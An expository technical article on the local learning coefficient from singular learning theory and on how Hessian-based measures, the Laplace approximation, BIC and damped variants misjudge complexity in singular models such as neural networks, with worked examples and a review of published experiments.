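# Hessian-based complexity measures and the local learning coefficient in singular models

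## The Hessian, singular models and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures the complexity of a trained neural network. It describes how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings with nearly as good a loss shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters. Neural networks are the standard example of such models. An older family of complexity measures is based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The Hessian's trace, rank and determinant each summarize the curvature of the loss around the trained network in one number.

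λ is known exactly for only a few kinds of model, so researchers usually estimate it with a sampler. They run gradient descent with added noise near the trained network for thousands of steps and record how much the loss rises. This is slow. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, ran eight independent chains of 4,000 steps each and spent about an hour on a TPU (Google's AI chip) per training run. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked λ through the training of ResNet18, an image classifier. In one set of experiments, they took 3,000 sampler steps for every 1,000 training steps, on batches four times as large, so estimating λ required processing about twelve times as many images as training did. Most of this work would be unnecessary if a few curvature numbers gave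 the same answer. Whether they can depends on what λ measures and how much of that information the second derivatives contain.

### The loss near a minimum

Write $w$ for the network's $d$ parameters taken together and $n$ for the number of training examples. The training loss is the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct outputs,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

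a form that covers the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models as well as the squared error of regression. The population loss $L(w)$ is the same average over the whole distribution from which the data come. The theory defines λ with $L$, while a practitioner only has $L_n$.

Let $w^*$ be a minimum and $u$ a small step away from it. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the Taylor expansion of the loss begins with the quadratic term:

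$$L(w^*+u) = L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H u + \text{(terms of third and higher order)}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian at $w^*$. Because $H$ is symmetric, rotating the axes can turn the quadratic term into a sum of squares, $\tfrac12(h_1u_1^2 + \dots + h_du_d^2)$. The $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. They measure the curvature in $d$ independent directions, and at a minimum none of them is negative. The loss climbs steeply in directions where $h_i$ is large. If $h_i = 0$, the quadratic term contributes nothing in that direction and the loss depends on the higher-order terms, so it may stay constant or rise like $u_i^4$ or $u_i^6$.

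### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics assumes that zero eigenvalues do not occur. A model is *regular* if different parameters always give different functions and if its Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's probabilities respond to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are *singular*. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, points out that the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian at the best parameter whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define singularity through the loss alone, calling a model singular if several parameters minimise the loss or if the Hessian at a minimiser has a zero eigenvalue.

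Neural networks meet both conditions. Take a single hidden neuron with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, which computes $b\max(0, ax)$. Multiplying $a$ by any positive number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so a whole curve of parameters gives the same function. If one point on the curve minimises the loss, they all do, so the gradient is zero along the curve and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the curve's direction. For feedforward networks built from such neurons, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that the Hessian is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true function. Other redundancies depend on where training ends up. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which lets the corresponding row of the preceding matrix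 take any values without changing the function.

Redundancy and zero curvature do not always occur together, though. The one-parameter loss $w^4$ has zero second derivative at its only minimiser. Swapping two hidden neurons, by contrast, produces a distant copy of the same network, which makes the parameters non-unique without flattening the loss around either copy. A local measure of complexity should not depend on distant copies, so it helps to define regular and singular separately at each parameter. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) does this by calling a model regular at a parameter if the Fisher information matrix is positive definite there, and singular otherwise.

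### Defining λ by volume

Draw a small ball around $w^*$, small enough that no parameter inside it has a lower loss than $w^*$. For a tolerance ε, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than ε. Lau and colleagues, adapting a theorem of Watanabe's to a single minimum, define the local learning coefficient by the way this volume shrinks. As ε goes to zero,

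$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and $m$ is a positive whole number, the multiplicity. The law holds for any loss that is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near each point. When $m = 1$ the logarithm drops out, and cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten cuts the volume by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$. A small λ means that good parameters remain plentiful even at strict tolerances. The size of the ball does not matter in the end: Muta and Imaizumi define λ as the limit of the exponent as the ball's radius shrinks to zero, and prove that the limit always exists.

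Lau and colleagues work through two losses in two parameters that show how much the exponent can vary. The first is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, whose Hessian has both eigenvalues equal to 2. The parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1 and $m = 1$.

The second loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$. Its second derivatives are $2w_2^4$, $8w_1w_2^3$ and $12w_1^2w_2^2$, and all of them vanish at the origin, so the Hessian there is the zero matrix. The loss is not zero nearby, however. It vanishes on the two axes and is positive everywhere else. To find the area inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, fix $w_2$ and ask which $w_1$ qualify: those with $|w_1| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}/w_2^2$. When $|w_2|$ is below $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ this bound is larger than 1, so every $w_1$ in the square qualifies. Adding up the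 four quadrants gives

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left[\varepsilon^{1/4} + \int_{\varepsilon^{1/4}}^{1}\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_2^2}\,dw_2\right] = 8\,\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\,\varepsilon^{1/2}.$$

For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the region where the loss is within tolerance has an area of about 0.0003 for the round bowl and about 0.76 for the second loss, out of a square of area 4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks that region by a factor of 10,000 for the bowl and about 10 for the second loss.

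The local learning coefficient λ is defined at a point, so the same loss can have different coefficients at different points. Near the minimum $(0, \tfrac12)$, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ behaves like a constant multiple of $w_1^2$ with $w_2$ free, so λ is 1/2 there.

A multiplicity above 1 appears when two directions tie. Levine uses $a^2b^2$, for which the same integral gives an area of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\log(1/\varepsilon) + 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so λ = 1/2 and $m = 2$. This loss also has a zero Hessian at the origin, so two losses can have the same second derivatives at a point but differ in λ by a factor of two. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, base their argument against Hessian-based measures on such a pair.

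If the loss is a product of even powers, $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$, then λ is the smallest of the numbers $1/(2k_j)$, and $m is the number of variables that share that value. Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of variables brings any analytic loss into this form, though the formula for λ must then be corrected for how the change distorts volume. This is why λ is always rational. Mathematicians also use this method to compute λ by hand, although the algebra is feasible only for small models. Watanabe does this for a three-parameter neural network with loss $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$ and finds λ = 3/4.

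In a regular model none of this is necessary. If every $h_i$ is positive, the parameters within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid, to leading order, whose half-axes have length $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$. With $v_d$ for the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx v_d\,\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots h_d}}.$$

So a regular model has λ = $d/2$ and $m = 1$. The curvatures affect only the constant in front, not the exponent, as long as none of them is zero. In a singular model λ is at most $d/2$ and usually smaller. For example, Watanabe's three-parameter network has λ = 3/4, while a regular model with three parameters would have 3/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters near a point, and note that it need not be a whole number.

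### Why λ counts as complexity

The case for calling λ a complexity comes from Bayesian statistics. The *evidence* is the probability that a model gives to the data once its parameters are averaged over a prior $\varphi(w)$, and its negative logarithm is the *free energy*. Restricted to the neighbourhood $B$ of one minimum, the free energy is

$$F_n = -\log\int_{B} e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

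A low free energy means that the region as a whole predicted the data well. Watanabe's central theorem, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give it, describes its growth with the amount of data:

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows.

The volume law explains the shape of this formula. If we ignore the difference between training and population loss and take the prior to be constant, factoring out $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ leaves an integral that weights each parameter by $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where ε is its excess loss. Parameters with excess loss far above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. Those within about $1/n$ contribute roughly their volume, $V(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a constant. With $n$ examples one can hardly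 tell apart parameters whose losses differ by less than $1/n$, so the penalty measures the information needed to single out that indistinguishable region within the prior.

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the penalty is $(d/2)\log n$. This is the penalty term in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians derive by replacing the loss with its quadratic part (the Laplace approximation). In the general formula, λ replaces $d/2$ and so takes over the role of the parameter count. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that when two solutions have similar losses, the gap in their free energy is approximately the difference in their λ times $\log n$.

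When two solutions have different losses, the number of examples can determine which has the lower free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher per example than solution B and a λ 50 lower. At 100,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 100 to its free energy relative to B's and its lower λ subtracts about 576, so A has the lower free energy. At a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 691, so B, the more complex solution, has the lower free energy.

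The same coefficient appears in data compression, where it can be interpreted without a prior. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who first transmits a description of a fitted model and then the data encoded with that model. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a bounded term. The description of the model can be short when the region of acceptable parameters is large, because the sender can specify them less precisely. When $m = 1$, each halving of an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description. The coefficient also determines the expected error on new data of predictions averaged over the Bayesian posterior. When the model can represent the true distribution, this error, measured as the divergence from that distribution, is λ/n to leading order.

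The free-energy formula requires a bound on how much the log-likelihood varies near the minimum. This bound holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The theorems also concern Bayesian learning, and Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent favours solutions of small λ in the same way.

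λ measures how finely a particular model must tune its parameters to implement a function, not how complicated the function is in itself. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 blends two functions, $w^8f_1 + (1-w^8)f_2$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At $w = 0$ the model computes the lookup table, and λ = 1/16 because the squared error grows like $w^{16}$ near that point. At $w = 1$ it computes the identity, and λ = 1/2. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution for this contrived model. Because λ depends on the model as well as the function, comparisons across architectures need care.

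### Smooth changes of coordinates

A good measure should not depend on arbitrary choices of parameterisation, but curvature does. For example, if the loss is $w^2$ and we measure the parameter in different units, $w = 10v$, the loss becomes $100v^2$ and the Hessian goes from 2 to 200, although the model is the same. Muta and Imaizumi cite earlier work showing that reparameterisation can change the flatness of a minimum arbitrarily.

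The exponent λ does not change under a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, as Lau and colleagues explain. Such a change scales volume locally by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, which stays between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ close to the minimum. The new volume therefore lies between $c_1V(\varepsilon)$ and $c_2V(\varepsilon)$ at every tolerance ε. Constant factors change $c$ in the volume law but not λ or $m$. In the example with $w = 10v$, the volume falls by a factor of ten at every ε and λ stays at 1/2.

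The invariance requires both the change of coordinates and its inverse to be smooth. Substituting $w = v^3$ turns $w^2$ into $v^6$ and lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 1/6, because the inverse, a cube root, has infinite slope at zero and the stretching factor is not bounded away from zero. The invariance also holds only in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, since the volume at any fixed tolerance does change.

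### Estimating λ by sampling

Computing $V(\varepsilon)$ directly is hopeless in millions of dimensions, so the standard estimator works from the average loss of sampled parameters. Lau and colleagues draw parameters from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-t\,L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

and then compute

$$\hat\lambda = t\,\bigl(\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad t = n\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

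The number $t$ sets how heavily the sampler weights the loss; with 50,000 training examples it is about 4,600. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back towards $w^*$. Without this pull, the sampler could drift to another minimum, whereas λ describes a single neighbourhood. The pull replaces the hard boundary of a ball around $w^*$. Lau and colleagues conjecture, so far without proof, that for suitable γ this replacement leaves the coefficient unchanged.

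If we ignore the pull and assume the volume law holds with $m = 1$, the amount of parameter space at excess loss ε is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler weights this by $e^{-t\varepsilon}$, so the excess loss of a sampled parameter follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. The formula multiplies this mean by $t$, which gives λ. The estimate is low when a network's parameters can change a lot without raising the loss much.

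The choice of β comes from Watanabe, who proved that for each data set there is exactly one β between 0 and 1 at which the average sampled value of $nL_n$ equals the free energy, and that this β approaches $1/\log n$ as the data set grows. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from that average and dividing by $\log n$ isolates λ in the free-energy formula, which gives the estimator above. In practice, researchers often tune $t$. Carroll and colleagues used $t = 30$ with γ = 0.01, while Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 in their main experiments.

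The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which differs little from ordinary training. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the data and multiplies the negative gradient by $t$. It adds a pull towards $w^*$, equal to γ times the displacement from the current parameters to $w^*$, and moves the parameters by half the step size times this sum. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, with variance equal to the step size. The gradient keeps the loss low while the noise spreads the samples across the low-loss region.

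The early steps of a chain still reflect its starting point, so researchers discard them. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their main experiments and averaged the loss over the rest. To save computation, their implementation reuses the batch losses the sampler already computed for its gradients. Chains ran for 10,000 steps on linear networks with about a thousand parameters and for 50,000 steps on those with 100 million.

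## The Laplace approximation to the Bayesian evidence

The Laplace approximation estimates the free energy near a minimum without a sampler. It replaces the loss there with a quadratic, which turns the evidence into an integral with a known answer. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992, and researchers still use it to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. In a regular model, it gives the right growth of the free energy with $n$, so one can read λ off the Hessian, but the formula fails in a singular model, and the usual repairs err in opposite directions.

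### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the evidence near one minimum $w^*$, which is the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$ over the neighbourhood $B$. The free energy $F_n$ is the negative logarithm of this integral. In this section, unless stated otherwise, $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss $L_n$, since that is the loss practitioners can differentiate, and $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. We assume for now that every $h_i$ is positive.

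Expanding the loss to second order, with axes along the eigenvectors of $H$, gives

$$nL_n(w^*+u) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{n}{2}\sum_{i=1}^d h_i u_i^2.$$

When $n$ is large, the integrand is negligible except very close to $w^*$. The prior hardly changes over so small a region, so we can replace it with its value $\varphi(w^*)$. For the same reason, extending the integral from the neighbourhood $B$ to the whole space adds almost nothing. The integral then splits into $d$ separate Gaussian integrals, one per direction:

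$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-n h_i u^2/2}\,du = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n h_i}}.$$

Multiplying them together and taking the negative logarithm yields the Laplace approximation,

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + \frac12\log\det H - \frac d2\log 2\pi - \log\varphi(w^*),$$

where $\det H$ is the product $h_1h_2\cdots h_d$. In regular models the error shrinks like $1/n$, according to Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*.

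The complexity penalty is $(d/2)\log n + \tfrac12\log\det H$. Along direction $i$, parameters within about $1/\sqrt{nh_i}$ of the minimum fit the data almost equally well, and the penalty adds up the information needed to locate these intervals. A hundred times more data makes every interval ten times narrower and adds log 10, or about 2.3, per parameter. A hundred times more curvature in one direction also adds 2.3, but this amount does not grow with $n$. As in the volume law for regular models, the curvatures therefore affect only the constant term. That term still matters when comparing two minima of the same regular network. They share the same $d/2$, so if their losses and prior densities are also equal, their approximate evidence differs only through $\log\det H$.

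### What a zero eigenvalue does to it

If one eigenvalue is zero, the Gaussian integral in that direction becomes the integral of 1 over the whole line, which is infinite. In the formula, the term $\tfrac12\log 0$ makes the penalty minus infinity and the evidence infinite. This is impossible for a classifier, because the evidence is an average of probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The derivation fails where it assumes that the integrand is concentrated near $w^*$. In a flat direction, only the prior, the edge of the neighbourhood or the higher-order terms of the loss can keep the integral finite, and the derivation discarded all three. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore restrict the quadratic expansion to models with an invertible Fisher matrix and use Watanabe's expansion elsewhere.

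Computed eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, which can hide the problem. If rounding error gives a flat direction an eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$, that direction contributes −13.8 to the penalty, while an eigenvalue of $10^{-9}$ contributes −10.4. In a network with a million flat directions, this difference changes the free energy by about 3.5 million. Some computed eigenvalues are also negative and have no real logarithm.

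### Three repairs

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978, avoids the determinant altogether. It keeps only the terms that grow with the amount of data:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac d2\log n.$$

Statisticians usually state BIC at twice this size. Computing it requires neither a Hessian nor a prior, which explains much of its popularity. However, BIC does imply a prior. Mattei explains that it approximates the evidence more accurately if the prior carries about as much information as a single observation. In a singular model, one observation carries no information about a flat direction, yet the BIC penalty still includes $\tfrac12\log n$ for that direction, as it does for every other.

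Another repair is to leave out the zero eigenvalues. The penalty then becomes $(r/2)\log n$ plus half the logarithm of the pseudo-determinant, where the Hessian rank $r$ is the number of non-zero eigenvalues and the pseudo-determinant is their product. It is hard to decide which eigenvalues count as zero. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) chooses the cut-off by cross-validation, but to invert the Hessian, not to compute the evidence. Pseudo-determinants with different numbers of factors are also hard to compare, because changing the parameters' units changes them by different amounts. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) has the same problem with a singular prior matrix, and compares evidences only when the number of active dimensions is the same.

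Damping keeps all the eigenvalues and uses the prior to make the integral finite. Take a Gaussian prior centred at zero with precision α, that is, with variance 1/α in every direction, and let $w^*$ now minimise the loss and the prior's penalty together. The exponent in direction $i$ has curvature $nh_i + \alpha$, so the Gaussian integral is $\sqrt{2\pi/(nh_i+\alpha)}$. The prior contributes a factor $\sqrt{\alpha/2\pi}$ per direction, and their product is $(1+nh_i/\alpha)^{-1/2}$. Therefore

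$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\log\left(1+\frac{nh_i}{\alpha}\right).$$

A zero eigenvalue now contributes log 1, which is zero. An eigenvalue far above α/n contributes nearly $\tfrac12\log(nh_i/\alpha)$. With $n = 10^6$ and α = 1, an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$ falls in between and contributes 0.35. As $n$ grows with the eigenvalues fixed, every non-zero one eventually rises above α/n, and the sum grows as $(r/2)\log n$. Damping therefore has the same growth as dropping the zeros but needs no cut-off. (The smooth count of eigenvalues above a threshold that it implies is the effective dimension, which a later section takes up.)

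The repairs thus treat a zero-curvature direction differently. BIC adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ for it, while dropping and damping add none. If the loss is constant along the direction, the penalty should be zero, since more data never narrows the range of acceptable values. If the loss rises at higher order, neither penalty is correct.

### A loss that grows like the fourth power

The simplest such loss has one parameter and an excess population loss $K(w) = w^4$. Its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Ignore sampling noise for the moment and take a standard normal prior, so α = 1. Substituting $w = n^{-1/4}x$ takes the amount of data out of the integral:

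$$\int e^{-nw^4}\,dw = n^{-1/4}\int e^{-x^4}\,dx \approx 1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

The prior is nearly flat over the narrow range that matters, so it changes the evidence only by a constant factor. The penalty grows as $\tfrac14\log n$, so λ = 1/4. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) proves the general version for products of even powers, with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor.

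With a million examples, $\tfrac14\log n$ is about 3.5, and the constant brings the total penalty to 3.8. BIC treats the direction as fully curved and gives $\tfrac12\log n$, or 6.9. Damped Laplace treats it as fully flat and gives $\tfrac12\log(1+0)$, which is zero at every $n$. The true factor in the evidence is about 0.023, so BIC's factor of 0.001 is more than twenty times too small, and damped Laplace's factor of 1 is more than forty times too large.

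The table compares the growth rates, in units of log n, for several losses at the origin. All the values of λ except the one for $w^4$ come from the previous section.

| Excess loss | $d$ | $r$ | True λ | BIC, $d/2$ | Dropping or damping, $r/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
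| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$ | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

In each row, λ lies between the estimates in the last two columns. This is true in general, since the next section proves that $r/2 \le \lambda \le d/2$. The two estimates are far apart when many eigenvalues are zero.

A very small neural network shows the same gap. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider a single hidden neuron that computes $\theta_1\tanh(\theta_2x)$ when the true output is zero apart from noise. Near the origin the loss behaves like a multiple of $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, so the Hessian is zero at the origin, while λ = 1/2 and $m = 2$. With a million examples, the part of the penalty that grows with $n$, $\tfrac12\log n - \log\log n$, is about 4.3. BIC gives 13.8, and damped Laplace gives zero when it uses the curvature at the origin.

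Sampling noise can make the damped penalty grow with $n$, at least in this example. Suppose a model predicts $w^2$ for outputs that are pure noise with mean zero and variance 1/2. Its excess population loss is $w^4$, but its excess training loss is $w^4 - 2\bar y w^2$, where $\bar y$ is the average of the observed outputs. At the minimum of the training loss, the curvature $h$ is $4|\bar y|$ if $\bar y$ is negative and $8\bar y$ if it is positive. Since $|\bar y|$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, the product $nh$ grows like $\sqrt n$, and the damped penalty grows as $\tfrac14\log n$. With noise-free outputs, the training loss is $w^4$ and the damped penalty stays at zero.

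### Rao's test on linear models

Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured how far BIC goes wrong in a setting where the exact evidence is available. The model is a linear regression with redundant parameters,

$$y_i = x_i^\top B\theta + \text{noise},$$

where $B$ is a fixed matrix of rank $r$ and θ holds $d$ parameters. If $r$ is smaller than $d$, there are $d-r$ directions in which θ can move without changing any prediction. The noise and the prior on θ are Gaussian, so the evidence has a closed form. Rao drew synthetic data sets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and more examples, computed the exact log evidence and BIC's approximation to it, and fitted a straight line to the difference as a function of log n. A second approximation used the penalty $(r/2)\log n$ in place of $(d/2)\log n$. Rao calls the approximation with $d/2$ "Laplace/BIC", but it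 contains no determinant and is simply BIC.

With six parameters and ranks from 1 to 6, one representative run gave these slopes:

| Rank $r$ | Expected BIC slope, $-(6-r)/2$ | Measured BIC slope | Measured slope with penalty $r/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

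BIC underestimates the log evidence by $(d-r)/2$ per unit of $\log n$, and replacing $d$ with $r$ removes nearly all of the error. At rank 1 and 10,000 examples, the error is about 23, up to a constant, which makes the model look about ten billion times less probable than it is.

The sign needs care, because Rao's Proposition 3 has it reversed. The proposition gives BIC's log evidence minus the exact log evidence as $+\tfrac{d-r}{2}\log n$. But BIC subtracts $\tfrac d2\log n$ from the fit and the exact evidence subtracts only $\tfrac r2\log n$, so the difference is

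$$-\frac d2\log n + \frac r2\log n = -\frac{d-r}{2}\log n.$$

The negative slopes in the experiment agree with this calculation. BIC penalises the redundant model too much, as Rao also notes when discussing the results. Rao's proposed estimator of λ contains a similar error. It is minus one half of the slope of the log evidence against log n, but the log evidence falls as λ log n, not 2λ log n. The fit to the data also has to be subtracted first, since it grows in proportion to $n$.

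These experiments are good evidence against counting parameters but little evidence against using curvature. The loss in a linear regression is exactly quadratic. Its minimum is a *clean valley*, meaning that all the zero-curvature directions run along a smooth set of equally good parameters and the loss has no higher-order growth along them. In such a valley λ = $r/2$, so a Laplace formula that used the rank would have the right growth. Damped Laplace is exact for these models. Rao's closed form contains the term $\tfrac12\log\det(I + \tau^2S_n/\sigma^2)$, where $S_n$ is the unnormalised matrix of input products, τ² the prior variance and σ² the noise variance. Since $S_n/\sigma^2$ is $n$ times the Hessian and $1/\tau^2$ is the prior precision, this term is the damped penalty.

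Rao also compared two ways of writing the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. The exact log evidences were −297.53 and −297.76, so the redundant columns made almost no difference. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, a gap of nearly 8.

Overcounting can also worsen predictions on real data. Mattei compared BIC with sBIC for choosing the rank of the coefficient matrix in reduced-rank regression, using three data sets with 30 inputs and 20 outputs. sBIC, a criterion by Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer, averages over the learning coefficients the model might have, because the right one depends on the unknown true distribution. Over 1,000 replications, the model selected by sBIC had a mean squared error of 14.7 on one data set, compared with 16.5 for BIC's choice and 14.9 for the full model without selection. On the second data set, sBIC's error was 9.79 and BIC's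 was 10.5. On the third, both had an error of 8.67.

### The dispute over degeneracy

Two influential papers used the Laplace approximation to estimate the evidence for neural networks, while acknowledging that these models are degenerate. Lau and colleagues later cited both papers as examples of how not to handle this degeneracy. However, Lau and colleagues and the two papers are partly discussing different kinds of degeneracy.

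In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) asked why a model that can memorise random labels still generalises when the labels are real. They trained logistic regression, with 784 weights and a bias, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones, using either the true labels or random ones. For each strength of regularisation, they compared the Laplace evidence with that of a null model that guesses every label at random. With random labels, the evidence always favoured the null model. With true labels, it favoured the trained model over a range of regularisation strengths and peaked at the strength where test loss was lowest.

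Smith and Le then raised two obstacles to using the evidence in deep networks. The Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is too large to compute, and permuting hidden units produces many equivalent minima, which they call degeneracy. They argued that these issues are "not a major limitation", but only because intuition from simple cases is enough to explain the phenomena they were studying. As the previous section noted, permuted copies do not flatten the loss around the original minimum. In a network with 800 hidden units, the 800! copies together lower the total free energy by about 4,550, but this reduction does not grow with $n$ and does not affect the evidence near a single minimum.

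Smith and Le's formula also doesn't break down at zero curvature, because they expand the regularised loss, whose Hessian eigenvalues already include the prior precision. Their penalty is half the sum of the logarithms of these eigenvalues, each first divided by the prior precision. This is the damped penalty in other notation. It handles their logistic regression well for the same reason it handles Rao's models, which is that the flat directions have no higher-order growth. In the logistic regression, the weights on pixels at the image border are flat directions because those pixels are blank in every picture.

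Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, defined the entropy of a minimum as minus half the average logarithm of its Hessian eigenvalues, so that wide minima have high entropy. They noted that this definition assumes non-zero eigenvalues. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 1,320 parameters to tell aeroplanes from cars on 500 small images, repeating the training 50 times from different starting points. About 10% of the eigenvalues were slightly negative. They took the magnitude of the most negative one as the scale of numerical error and ignored every eigenvalue smaller than that. After this correction, networks with higher entropy tended to make fewer errors on new images. They concluded that the argument still holds qualitatively when the Hessian is singular.

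Zhang and colleagues' experiments with linear networks show how fragile that conclusion is. One design had 77 parameters and five training examples, so the Hessian had only five non-zero eigenvalues. Entropy still correlated with the error on new data. But in the simplest such network, which multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, the single non-zero eigenvalue is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so it changes along the curve of equally good parameters even though the function stays the same. The correlation depended on the usual practice of starting both layers at a similar scale, and it weakened when they started the layers at very different scales. They concluded that "a more nuanced metric is needed" for flat minima with singular Hessians.

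Lau and colleagues quote that remark in their reply. They attribute the undamped formula, with $(d/2)\log n$ and $\tfrac12\log\det H$, to both papers and object that $\log\det H$ is ill-defined for neural networks. They write that the formula holds only for "a very benign type of degeneracy" and that the general case needs $\lambda \log n$. If the formula is taken literally, permuted copies are benign in this sense, because each is an isolated minimum with its own determinant. If the zero eigenvalues are dropped or damped, clean valleys are benign too. The objection about the undefined determinant therefore doesn't apply to Smith and Le's damped version, but the objection about growth still does. On $w^4$ without sampling noise, the damped formula gives a finite penalty that grows at the wrong rate.

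It is less clear how much this matters for the two papers' conclusions. Both mainly aimed to rank solutions, and a constant-order quantity can be informative for that even if the growth rate is wrong. Neither checked its approximation against a measured λ, so their correlations cannot show that the penalty itself was right.

### Laplace evidence in current practice

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, describe the damped formula as widely used in Bayesian deep learning. Researchers usually train a network, then compute the penalty for different values of α and keep the α that gives the highest evidence. They tend to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which estimates curvature from first derivatives of the network's outputs and so has no negative eigenvalues.

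Its users defend it mainly on practical grounds. Pal and Rai note that it selects α from the training data alone, so it needs no validation set. *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning* lists among the method's attractions that it gives an explicit formula for the evidence and works on a network that has already been trained. *NestyNet* uses it to set regularisation strengths without trial and error when fitting functions from physics. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) uses it to integrate out latent parameters and states that their posterior must be approximately Gaussian. That condition fails in a direction where the loss grows like $w^4$.

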